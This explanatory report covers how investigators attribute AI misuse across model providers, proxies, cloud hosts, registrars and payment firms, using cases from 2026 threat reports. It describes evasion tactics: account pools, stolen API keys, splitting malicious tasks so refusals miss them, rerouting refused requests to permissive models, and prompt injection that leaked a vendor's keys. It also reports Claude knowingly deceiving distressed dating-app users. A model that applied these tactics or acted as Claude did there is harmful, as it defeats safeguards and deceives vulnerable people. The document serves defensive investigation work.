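# Tracing AI misuse across model providers, cloud hosts, domain registrars and payment companies

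## What does misuse across several providers look like?

People who use AI for fraud, hacking, propaganda or spying also need servers, web addresses, social media accounts and usually some way to take payment. They rent, buy or steal these from different companies, and some use more than one AI model. Each company holds one part of the evidence, such as the text a model wrote, the name on a server bill or the bank account that received the money. Tracing the misuse means combining these parts and judging who was behind the activity. Investigators call this judgement an attribution.

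A model provider is a company that runs an AI model and sells access to it through an app or an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to the model. Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini) publish threat reports about operations they have found on their services, and most public knowledge of the subject comes from these reports. The providers choose which cases to include. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, says that it features notable and novel cases over typical ones. Still, it does seem normal for operations to spread across companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that threat activity is "seldom limited to one platform" and not always limited to one AI model.

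In this report, an agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a browser or other software. The operator is the person or group that runs a misuse operation, even if they use someone else's accounts. Operators often do, which is much of the reason they are hard to trace.

### The dating-app network GTG-15001

Anthropic gives each actor it catches misusing Claude a number and the prefix GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". GTG-15001 is an app studio in China that built and ran more than 20 dating apps for users in the United States. The studio advertised the apps as fully human, but about three in four of the profiles in a user's feed were personas operated by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these personas, which sent roughly 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 per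 person.

The remaining quarter of the profiles belonged to human gig workers, whom the studio recruited by invitation and paid per message, video call and social media follow. They handled the checks a suspicious user might try, such as asking for a live call. Messages and matches used up a quota, which users paid in-app coins to refill. The apps' software faked likes and profile visitors, played pre-recorded video when no worker was free, and kept a record of users who seemed to doubt that their matches were human.

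The studio used three AI models. Claude carried on the conversations. Its system prompt, a block of standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation, instructed it never to disclose that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos or calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed sequence of stages. A smaller model from another company drafted three possible replies for each message a gig worker had to answer, and the worker tapped one. The smaller model also scored faces for attractiveness and moderated photos and voice recordings. An image-editing model made the profile pictures. Anthropic did not name either of the other models.

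None of the model providers could see much of the fraud in its own traffic. Requests for a flattering portrait or for three short replies to a flirtatious message are not suspicious. Claude's conversations revealed little more, because the system prompt resembled that of any role-play or companion app, and no single exchange showed the charges or the false advertising. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognized the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character in its reply. Anthropic has not said what first drew its attention. The studio also built the apps with Claude, and that coding work was probably better evidence than the chats, since Anthropic cites developer documentation that is unlikely to have appeared in them.

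Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the studio used Chinese proxy services (also called resellers or relays), which pass customers' requests to a model provider under their own accounts. Much of this access ran through throwaway "organisations", the customer records in which Anthropic holds users, billing details and API keys. An API key is a secret string that lets software use the model and bills the key's owner. The studio's employees also held some accounts directly. GTG-15001 had what investigators call an account chain, a series of accounts, at one company or several, between an operator and the service it finally uses. It also had an account pool, a set of many accounts that an operator rotates so that no single ban stops the work. Its API traffic passed through a server in the United States, so Anthropic received that server's IP address (the number that identifies a machine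 on the internet) instead of the studio's.

The apps' backend, the part that users never see, ran on Google Cloud, a cloud host that rents out computers, storage and ready-made software services. The address that Anthropic published belongs to one of these services, which queues streams of messages. The studio also held at least three domain names, which it would have obtained through a registrar, a company that registers domain names and holds the registrant's details. One domain carried a marketing site and, on a subdomain, the servers that delivered content to the apps. Another carried the web app that the gig workers used. The third domain and the name of the Google Cloud backend both contain the string "heyhru". This small overlap lets an outsider connect a registrar's customer with a cloud host's customer without seeing either company's files.

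Apple and Google distributed the apps through their stores, and the studio had prepared for their reviewers. One piece of interface code ran only while a store was reviewing the app. The programmers gave the same components different names in each of the 20-odd versions to defeat the similarity checks that stores use to link apps. A browser window inside the app could send users to outside payment processors, and the studio could use its own server to hide this during a review.

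Those processors are one kind of payment company, a term that covers any firm through which money moves, including card networks, banks, crypto exchanges and issuers of stablecoins (crypto tokens tied to the value of a currency). In this case money also went out to the gig workers, who could cash out their earnings once they passed a low threshold, so someone's payment records list them.

### Who holds which records

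The table describes the usual position of each kind of company. What a particular firm keeps, and for how long, depends on its contracts and on the law where it operates.

| Company | Records it holds | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts and outputs; account and billing details; API keys; times and IP addresses of requests | What the operator did with the output; work done on other providers' models; the real customer behind a proxy service |
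| Proxy service | Its own customers' accounts and payments; often copies of the requests it passes on | The operator's apps, servers and victims, except where a prompt mentions them |
| Cloud host | Customer's name and billing details; log-ins; traffic records; the data stored on its machines | The content of encrypted traffic; payments made elsewhere; anything the operator runs on other machines |
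| Registrar | Registrant's name, contact and payment details; registration dates; technical settings of the domain | The site's visitors; what the site does; often, whether the registrant gave a real name |
| App store | Publisher's identity and payout details; the submitted code; purchases through the store's own billing | Features that the operator switches on after review; payments outside the store |
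| Payment company | Payer, payee, amount and time; the merchant's identity documents; the account that received the payout | The conversation that led to the payment; whether a person or a model wrote it; where the money went after it left for another firm |

A model provider may also lack the prompts. Some business customers have zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store their prompts and outputs. In another case, Anthropic found a platform that used access under this term to hide what its users were asking.

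One company can provide more than one of these services. In GTG-15001, Google was both the app store and the cloud host, so it held the publisher's details for the Android apps and the billing details for the backend. It is not publicly known whether anyone at Google compared the two.

### What Anthropic passed on and what it left out

Anthropic banned the accounts and organisations that it attributed to the operation. It gave Apple and Google the publisher identities behind the apps and details of how the studio had evaded review, and it gave other AI labs its findings about the models used in the non-conversational roles. It also published indicators, which are technical evidence that others can search for in their own systems. These were the domains, the address of the American server, the Google Cloud address, the internal names of two apps and ten brand names, including DORA, ROMI and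 LUMA.

Anthropic's account of the case mentions no police force, registrar or payment company among the recipients, although the company says in general terms that it shares intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. The account does not name the payment processors or trace where the money went. *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), published by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 on 11 September, noted that Anthropic had also not named the studio, given a figure for users' losses or said whether any victim had gone to the police. No one outside the company had verified the findings by that date. Later coverage could only set the case against national figures. *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*, from the Utah broadcaster KSL, reported that losses to romance scams had risen 38% in a year, but that figure covers all such scams and does not show how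 much these apps took.

Most of the gaps are expected, given the table. For example, a model provider has no record of a user's payment to an outside processor. The missing name is different, because Anthropic had the publisher identities and chose to share them privately. That choice is understandable, since the identities may be false and publishing a wrong name would do damage. But readers cannot tell how close Anthropic came to identifying the people behind the studio.

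### Other ways of combining models

GTG-15001 assigned its models to separate tasks and reached at least one of them through a provider that kept logs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a quite different case, which OpenAI had in mind when it wrote that misuse is not always limited to one AI model. In mid-October 2025, the user of an account that OpenAI linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. At the end of October, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

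The user regularly asked ChatGPT to edit such reports, which is how OpenAI learned of the other models. One monthly report claimed that teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. All three are open-weights models, so anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm the claim because it had no technical trace of the other models. There may also have been no second provider to ask, since the logs stay with the operator when a model runs on the operator's own hardware.

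OpenAI could check other parts of the reports against the open internet. One report named a hashtag that the campaign had launched, and investigators found it in small quantities on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, beside memes attacking Takaichi. Another document described a website that published dissidents' personal details under the label "pro-Japan exhibition hall", and investigators found a site with that phrase in its logo. These matches make it likely that the user was describing real operations, but they don't show which models the teams used. OpenAI found no sign that its own models had produced the material.

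Sometimes a software seller combines several providers' models in one product. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), a study by C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, describes companies that build ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude into software designed for scam operations. The study draws on interviews with scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. A scammer who buys such software uses several providers without opening an account at any of them, and the seller becomes another link in the account chain.

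Operators can also choose a model based on what it will refuse. The platform with the zero-data-retention channel served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models, and its developers added a fallback that sent requests Claude would decline to a competitor's model. Anthropic could see this because Claude had written much of the code, which the developers presented as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. In a case like this, the second provider receives the request without the history that made it suspicious.

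### Five levels of attribution

In published attributions, investigators sometimes conclude only that an account broke the rules and sometimes that a government paid for the work. Evidence for one conclusion may be useless for the other, so it helps to separate five levels of attribution: account, cluster, operator, named person or organisation, and sponsor.

A provider can attribute an act to an account, and justify a ban, using only its own logs, but the account's registered owner may have had nothing to do with the act. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, who took AI API keys during their break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The billing record for that key would have led an investigator to a victim of the break-ins.

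A cluster is a set of accounts or events that investigators judge to belong to one operator before they know who it is. They base this judgment on shared servers, payment cards, prompts or working hours. Anthropic used shared infrastructure to link, with high confidence, two groups of accounts in GTG-14022, a Chinese operation that wrote briefings on dissidents for officials. But unrelated accounts can also share infrastructure if they use the same proxy service. Anthropic examined one account that logged in through the same proxies as a banned account farm and found that it was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

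The same problem arises with illicit distillation, the covert, large-scale collection of one company's model outputs, without permission, to train another model. Anthropic attributed the largest such campaign it has measured to Alibaba. Alibaba's first pool held nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, which connected through residential proxies, services that send traffic through home internet connections so that it looks like ordinary household traffic. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from two other Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an investigator who attributed all of the pool's traffic to Alibaba would have been wrong about some of it.

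To describe an operator, investigators need something that stays the same when the accounts change, such as a nickname, home-made tools or a consistent choice of targets. GTG-20006, an espionage actor, included a Russian speaker who went by "JackPoterz" and whose methods and targets Anthropic found consistent with Russian state espionage. These details describe the person fairly well but don't identify them. Similarly, the public account of GTG-15001 covers a studio's location, product line, employees and pay scheme for gig workers, but doesn't name the studio.

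Naming the people behind online activity requires a record that ties it to a legal identity, and an AI model's logs seldom contain one that an investigator can trust. For example, *Fauxmantic Overtures*, a study by the network analysis firm Graphika, traced a different set of dating sites to SuccessfulMatch.com, Inc., which listed a shared business park in California and a UPS office in Ontario as its addresses. The study then used website registration records and email addresses in legal filings to associate the company with a Chinese national and with MoasongSoft, a developer of dating sites in China. Registrants can invent the details in a registration record, so the legal filings, which were made for a different purpose, strengthen the link considerably.

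The sponsor is whoever pays for the operation or gives the orders. Useful evidence shows a relationship between the sponsor and the operators, such as instructions, contracts or a customer's name on a deliverable. Anthropic found that two linked Iranian units, which it tracks as GTG-34007, had responded to tasks set by senior government officials. With GTG-14022, it had high confidence that the two groups of accounts belonged together, but only medium confidence that a contractor had done the work for government clients.

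Investigators do not always reach these levels in order. In GTG-50027, a single Claude subscriber was building a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic named the agency but described the subscriber only as probably an independent consultant in Bamako. Similarly, OpenAI's Chinese case involved one account, whose user OpenAI did not name, though it made a confident statement about the institution behind the account. Part of its evidence was that the "exhibition hall" website belonged to Spamouflage, a long-running influence network. Meta had attributed Spamouflage in 2023 to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement, so any mistake in Meta's finding would also weaken OpenAI's.

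## How do operators hide behind other accounts?

To trace an account to its operator, an investigator needs a record that connects the two, such as a payment card, a home internet address or a history of earlier use. Operators therefore look for accounts whose records lead to someone else, or to nobody. Most of the methods below are cheap and easy to combine. None erases all the evidence, but they tend to move it out of the model provider's reach.

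### Registering accounts in bulk

Operators with many accounts can keep working after losing some. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), from the Google team that tracks state hackers and online criminals, describes how operators have automated account creation. A China-linked cluster that Google calls UNC6201 tried to use a freely available script that registers premium accounts with AI providers and immediately cancels them. The script allegedly handles every step, including CAPTCHAs and text-message verification codes. Cancelling immediately presumably leaves the account usable until the trial or first billing period ends, at no further cost. Google found that operators were subsidising their work by abusing free trials and cycling through accounts.

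UNC5673, another China-linked cluster that targets governments in South and Southeast Asia, pooled accounts across providers using relay software that puts Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single access point. Google warns that such software can hide an individual user's traffic pattern from safety monitoring. For example, ten requests for one task might go out through ten accounts at three companies, so no single account would show the whole task.

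Using a pool of accounts mainly hides an operator's history, because providers judge an account partly by its past activity and a new account has almost none. The work itself is harder to disguise. In the case that Anthropic tracks as GTG-54006, one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce false news in favour of the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. The operator's program requested the same batch every time: 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Anthropic included this format in its published indicators. It expected the operator to come back with new accounts, so it built its detection around the behaviour. An operator whose requests varied more would have been harder to recognise.

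Bulk registration also leaves records outside the model provider. Every account needs an email address, and many need a payment card and a phone number that can receive a verification code. Alibaba's first distillation pool paid with virtual cards, so the card issuers should have some record of who funded the cards. The relay software may also keep records. Google lists management consoles that log requests and track usage across possibly hundreds of accounts. But the operator holds those logs, so an investigator would usually have to seize a machine to read them.

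### Proxy services with many customers

Operators who don't want to run a pool of accounts can pay a proxy service that does. Their requests then reach the model provider mixed with those of the service's other customers.

Many of those customers have probably done nothing worse than break the provider's terms. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, attributes this market's growth to regional restrictions and to prices that suit companies better than students or individual researchers. Chinese researchers, for example, submit many papers to the main AI conferences, although the leading American providers restrict access from China. Using a proxy service is therefore weak evidence of fraud or hacking. When a provider bans a proxy service's account, it cuts off a mix of customers and may learn very little about any one of them.

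Anthropic found one relay because the relay shared proxies with a banned account farm. Someone had created the relay's account with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it, and the account connected through anonymising servers in the United States. It exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of the relay's customers spent about an hour having Claude draft a complete grant application for sensitive life-science research. The account details were useless as evidence about this customer, but the application described the state-associated laboratory that would do the work.

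Other operators have given themselves away in the same way. Anthropic removed three accounts that were planning propaganda campaigns for Iranian state institutions. Their users had registered with foreign phone numbers and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. But they repeatedly told Claude their cities, institutions and roles, and some of the documents they produced had official branding in the footer. Operators who ask a model for help with their work have to explain that work, even if they connect through a proxy.

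Some sellers also hide the underlying model from their customers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) examined an underground toolkit whose sellers advertised it as a custom, privacy-preserving AI that ran on its own servers. Google found that it actually ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini. Investigators who believed the advertisement would have concluded that there was no model provider to ask, but Google had accounts it could examine, and it disabled the ones it identified.

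The proxy service's records would identify the customer, but they don't help a model provider much if the service is in a country whose courts and companies won't cooperate. Some services also sell AI developers their copies of customers' requests as training data, so a customer's prompts may reach more companies than if the customer had bought access directly.

### Stolen API keys

When an operator uses a stolen API key, the provider's billing record leads to the victim of the theft, as in the ShinyHunters case. Anthropic points out that the thief also gets something to resell and runs the work at someone else's expense.

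Owners often expose keys by accident, in public code, mobile apps or containers (ready-to-run software packages). Google found in February that attackers regularly harvested keys from relay platforms popular with people living under national censorship, so one insecure relay can supply several others. Average prices for stolen AI-related accounts more than doubled during the year, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, citing Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026). Some credential-stealing software now also searches the files where coding assistants store their keys.

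GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, offered cheap access to Claude but passed its customers' requests to a different model and installed software that stole their Anthropic log-ins. It then sold the log-ins to other resellers. A stranger's requests could then appear to come from a customer whose log-in was stolen. That customer might not be believed when they truthfully denied making the requests, because they had dealt with an illicit reseller.

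#### A month on other people's keys

In spring 2026, GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist, attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The month-long campaign ran entirely on stolen API keys. The operator built a scanner that searched publicly available containers for exposed keys and checked which ones worked. The operator's tool then rotated requests among the working keys, so that a little hostile traffic blended with each owner's normal use.

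Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the operator had gained internal access to at least 14. The operator stole an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party members and donors. Part of the data went into a dark web search engine, where the public could look up by name anyone linked to the targeted movement.

The keys belonged to various customers, but the operator still had to connect from somewhere, and Anthropic published the addresses and domains involved. The operator's choice of targets was probably also a clue, since requests about the same political organisations from several unrelated companies' keys may well come from one person. Anthropic has not said how it separated the operator's requests from the key owners', and it has not named the operator.

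#### One key, several victims

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014, kept using one stolen key. With it they broke into a French retail chain and probed a company that runs an online identity service. By Anthropic's account, they also continued an attack on a non-profit, and one affiliate went on building a shop for stolen payment-card records on a domain that imitated the French national police. The key hid the affiliates' names, but its reuse linked work that would otherwise have looked unrelated. An operator who rotates keys, as GTG-50029 did, avoids this link but has to find more keys.

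The affiliate with the card shop also carelessly exposed the access tokens of several Telegram bots and the address of a server used to prepare attacks. The same affiliate ran ten machines on Amazon's cloud that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for credentials. Amazon would normally have a billing record for those machines, but it might lead to another victim rather than the affiliate, because the affiliates created new cloud keys inside the accounts of companies they had broken into.

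#### Attacking a company with its own keys

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking actor who used to break into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms, later turned to attacking the AI industry. The actor fed malicious instructions to an AI vendor's automated software-testing system, which revealed the credentials it held, including working keys for several model providers. The actor's attacks then switched automatically to these keys and continued against both the vendor and unrelated targets. To a model provider, the attacks on the vendor would have looked like an authorised security test, with an AI company trying to break into its own systems.

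The actor went on to attack roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never got access to it. The attacks all came from the same infrastructure and used one method with small changes for each target. Their speed made them easier to connect. The switch of keys may have helped too, since a provider that saw the same task move from one key to another could match the two halves of the task.

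No single model provider could see all the activity on the vendor's keys. The vendor could connect that activity better than any provider because it could work out which keys it had lost together and which requests were its own. Investigators should generally ask the owner of a stolen key first, and the owner needs to know about the theft anyway.

Intruders can also run AI in a victim's cloud without stealing a key. Mitchell describes one who entered a company's cloud account with an exposed access token, turned on its AI services and rented computing power. A model provider would see only an established business starting to use a new service. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), a suspected China-linked group has run open-weights models inside compromised clouds, where no model provider could monitor the prompts. In such cases, only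 the cloud host and the victim have useful records.

### Splitting the work

Operators can also hide the purpose of their requests by giving each account or provider a part of the job that is too small to recognise. An Iranian actor, GTG-30006, used free accounts in 16 Claude organisations, each with a single user, to build malware and phishing pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. It did less well when the actor broke the project into ordinary web-development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions.

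Anthropic could reassemble those pieces because they were all on its own service. If an operator spreads the pieces over several companies, each company has to guess at the rest. In the Bangladeshi case, Anthropic had the image prompts but no images, so it could say only that the operator had probably taken the prompts to another company's model. Mitchell reports that Google found a China-linked group experimenting with an automated pipeline that queried several models to write attack scripts, draft phishing messages and fix errors.

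#### The life-sciences platform

The platform that sent refused requests to a competitor's model combined most of the tactics in this section. Many of its users had ties to civilian or military institutions. It routed their requests through US servers, which hid the users' locations, and its zero-retention channel hid the content. Many ordinary businesses want zero retention to protect confidential work, so the contract itself was not suspicious.

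The investigation began in May 2026, when one of Anthropic's classifiers, which are automated filters that check requests as they arrive, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application suggested that civilian researchers were behind the project, but the work was to take place at a military research institute, so Anthropic looked further. It found that the request would normally have gone through the platform, which suggests that this one came by another route.

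The developers were less careful than their customers. They coded through grey-market resellers and fake accounts outside the zero-retention channel, so Anthropic could read their requests. In this work they described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's refusals.

Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, helped partners take down the relay networks, and informed government authorities and the other affected AI labs. Within weeks, the developers were using consumer subscriptions registered under new identities, and the platform's users were still reaching Claude through partners that had zero data retention. Anthropic does not explain how it recognised the developers under their new names. It may well have recognised their code, since they were continuing the same project.

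After the ban, the developers wrote a test that failed if a sensitive prompt reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. If the rerouting worked, Anthropic would no longer receive the kind of request that had started its investigation, so its traffic from the platform would look cleaner. Anthropic has not reported what the other labs did with its warning.

The ban set the operator back by only days, much less time than an investigation normally takes, though Anthropic says the activity after it clarified the earlier findings. Alibaba recovered from a ban even more easily, by moving its traffic to an account pool it already had.

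### Agents that replace accounts and domains

Replacing a blocked domain or a banned account used to take someone an afternoon. GTG-20006, the espionage actor that included "JackPoterz", handed much of this work to AI agents. Its workflows researched and registered domains, set up hosting for phishing emails, sent the emails and watched for successful break-ins. When a security product detected the group's malware, agents rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. People stepped in mainly to edit the instructions that drove the phishing workflows.

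GTG-50020 used bots to open accounts on exchanges and online marketplaces. The bots signed up through residential proxies, got past the identity checks and stored the verified accounts for later. Anthropic doesn't say how much of this an AI model did. The actor also lured people to imitation verification pages that passed their details on to the genuine check, then captured their documents and the verified session. An exchange could then have a complete, genuine file on a customer who had never knowingly used the account, and an investigator who obtained the file would be led to the victim.

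Automation also makes technical evidence go out of date faster. SiliconANGLE, reporting on Google's September findings, describes a campaign in which an attacker's agents collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents rotated IP addresses without an operator's help, and their traffic came from the first victim's own addresses. Publishing a list of addresses the next day would have done little to stop such an operation.

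Operators still do some of the work themselves. Google said in the same report that it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. Anthropic describes operations that ran for hours or days with little supervision, but found that people chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. A consistent choice of targets can therefore still point to one operator.

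Agents also create evidence that a human operator would not, because a model has to receive the results of each step to choose the next one. If an agent registers forty domains using a model whose provider keeps logs, the provider may hold the full list, possibly before the operator has used any of them. The agent's instructions can be evidence too. In its influence cases, Anthropic found files of standing instructions that operators had reused almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. But even a provider with complete logs has to notice the activity.

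The last column of the table shows who most likely holds the missing link. If an operator combines tactics, an investigator may have to go to several of these holders in turn.

| Tactic | What the model provider sees | Who holds the missing link |
|---|---|---|
| Account pool | Many new accounts with little history, each doing a small share of the work | Email, phone and card companies used at sign-up; the operator's own relay logs |
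| Proxy service | One account with the mixed requests of many customers | The proxy service, which knows its customers and often keeps their requests |
| Stolen API key | A genuine customer with unusual requests or connections | The key's owner, who can say which requests were legitimate and how the key got out |
| AI run in a victim's cloud | An established business using a new service, or nothing if the model is open-weights | The cloud host and the victim |
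| Work split between providers | Its own part of the job, which may look harmless | The other model providers; the platform that divides the requests |
| Access through a partner with zero data retention | Account details and whatever a classifier catches on arrival, but no stored text | The partner or platform, if it keeps its own logs |
| Agents that replace accounts and domains | The agent's instructions and each step it takes, if the provider keeps logs | Registrars, cloud hosts and the companies where the agent opened accounts |

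## How does a model provider link accounts to one operator?

A registrar or card issuer can look up a particular domain or card only if somebody tells it which one to check. A model provider therefore tries to work out which of its own accounts belong to the same operator before contacting other companies. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on how its investigators work, the company attempts attribution after detection and investigation, and only "where the evidence allows".

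An investigation may start from a single account. After OpenAI passed on a tip about a repeat offender on its own platform, Anthropic found a Kenyan operation that mass-produced political posts. A tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner led to a Russian-run propaganda account in the Central African Republic. Automated filters start other investigations. Investigators then look for other accounts that share something with the first account.

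### Finding accounts with something in common

Investigators can use sign-up and connection records to compare accounts' network addresses, devices, payment cards, email addresses and opening times. Request metadata, the technical details that software sends with a prompt, may show which program made the request. Prompts can also match across accounts, as can the files that agents load when they start work. These include memory files, in which an agent keeps notes for later sessions, and skill files, which hold instructions for a recurring task.

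Investigators group accounts that share such attributes into a cluster. Some of the evidence may come from outside the provider's records. In GTG-54002, LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with political stories. The sites looked independent, but the agency had registered their domains within ten weeks and hosted them all behind a single deployment (one installation of the software on a host). Anthropic used the shared hosting to connect the sites to one operator, and published the deployment's identifier so that other companies could do the same.

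A shared network address is more ambiguous. Anthropic grouped three accounts under GTG-14021 because all three did surveillance work for China's local security apparatus, and two of them also used the same exit node of a commercial VPN. An exit node is the server that sends a VPN's customer traffic on to the internet, so everyone using it appears to have the same address. The match might mean that two offices had a common supplier, or only that both had picked a popular VPN.

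A provider can also link accounts that share no infrastructure. In GTG-84006, Anthropic linked several users to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group in exile, by how they worked. They used a shared agent platform, where each workspace had its own memory files listing banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts, and all the workspaces followed the same playbook. The users also kept referring to "our contract" and to the group's leadership, and at least four of them worked for its official media outlets. Anthropic thought the group's leaders had probably directed the work but could not confirm it.

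### How much is a match worth?

Investigators have to weigh each match between two accounts by its rarity. The standard tool is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the match if the accounts have the same operator, divided by the probability if they have different operators. An investigator starts with the prior odds, which are the odds that the accounts have the same operator before considering any matches, and multiplies them by the ratio for each match.

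The numbers in this example are invented because providers don't publish real ones. Suppose the odds that two accounts picked at random share an operator are 1 to 1,000,000. A provider then finds that two accounts connect through the same proxy address. If half of all pairs with one operator share a proxy address, and only one in 1,000 unrelated pairs does, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.001 = 500. The shared address raises the odds to 1 to 2,000, so on its own it is far from enough to link the accounts.

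The accounts also use the same private system prompt. Suppose that 60% of pairs with one operator share a prompt in this way, against one unrelated pair in 100,000. The ratio is then 0.6 ÷ 0.00001 = 60,000, and the odds become

1/1,000,000 × 500 × 60,000 = 30.

Odds of 30 to 1 are a probability of 30/31, or about 97%. But the investigator may then discover that the prompt ships with a public tool, which means many unrelated accounts will have it. If one unrelated pair in 1,000 shares the prompt, the prompt's likelihood ratio falls to 600. The odds drop to 0.3 to 1 and the probability to about 23%, so the accounts are more likely to belong to different people.

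A provider that searches all its accounts compares so many pairs that even very rare coincidences add up. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, of which roughly 500,000 have a common operator at these prior odds. About 150,000 of those would match on both the address and the prompt. Among the unrelated pairs, about 5,000 would match on both by coincidence if the prompt were private, but 500,000 would if it came with a public tool.

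Anthropic found that several of the hacking operations in its September report ran on publicly available agent frameworks such as PentAGI, or on derivatives of them. Two operators who download the same framework will have much the same instructions and divide the work between agents in much the same way. Shared changes to a framework are therefore better evidence that accounts belong to one operator than use of the same framework.

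#### Why the ratios can't always be multiplied

The multiplication assumes that the matches are independent. Both among accounts with the same operator and among accounts with different operators, sharing an address must not make sharing a prompt more likely. Proxy services break this assumption when their customers, who share addresses, also use software with the same built-in system prompt.

Suppose one in 50 pairs of unrelated customers behind the shared address also has the same prompt. Given that the address matches, the prompt's likelihood ratio is only 0.6 ÷ 0.02 = 30. The investigator who assumed the two matches were independent was 97% confident that one operator ran both accounts, but the correct probability is about 1.5%.

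| Where the shared prompt came from | Ratio for the address | Ratio for the prompt | Final odds | Probability of one operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator wrote it and kept it private | 500 | 60,000 | 30 to 1 | 97% |
| It ships with a public tool | 500 | 600 | 0.3 to 1 | 23% |
| The proxy service supplies it to its customers | 500 | 30 | 0.015 to 1 | 1.5% |

When a proxy service holds the accounts, "same operator" can mean either the service or a customer who sends requests through it. Correctly linking the accounts to the service doesn't show that one customer sent all the requests. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. An investigator needs one analysis to link those accounts to the network and another, request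 by request, to separate its customers.

Errors also build up when investigators join accounts in a chain, where the first account matches the second and the second matches the third. If each link has a 97% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, a chain of ten links has about a 74% chance of containing no mistake. One bad link can merge clusters that belong to different operators. Investigators can reduce this risk by requiring each account to match several others in the cluster.

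The harm from a wrong link depends on what the provider does with the cluster of accounts. Anthropic tries to attribute suspicious proxy accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them together instead of banning them one at a time. This makes sense against networks that replace each banned account, but one wrong link could cut off many unrelated customers.

### The distillation campaigns

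The fullest published examples of account linkage involve illicit distillation, probably because a company that wants millions of answers needs many accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed three distillation campaigns to the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

Repeated prompts helped show that the accounts were working together. In an approximate example from Anthropic, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support each insight with real data and complete reasoning. Any business might send that request, but coincidence is unlikely when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical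 patterns, which Anthropic took as a sign that DeepSeek was spreading the load to avoid detection and keep the service reliable.

None of this identifies a company. To do that, Anthropic relied mainly on request metadata, IP addresses and infrastructure. The metadata led Anthropic to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Anthropic has not said which details matched. An unusual username that also appears on an employee's public page would be strong evidence, but a common first name would be very weak evidence. The metadata was especially useful in Moonshot's case because the company had used several kinds of account and several routes to Claude, which made the accounts harder to recognise as one campaign.

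In the MiniMax case, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with MiniMax's public product roadmap. Timing is supporting evidence at best, because several developers may be preparing models at once. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. So many accounts switching together is good evidence that one organisation controlled them, though any distiller would have wanted the newer model. Anthropic said that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which is stronger support if those companies identified the actors independently.

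#### The September findings

By September, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese developers, in each case with high confidence. It published these counts for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in a proxy network |
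| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not published |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 during a ten-day campaign |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

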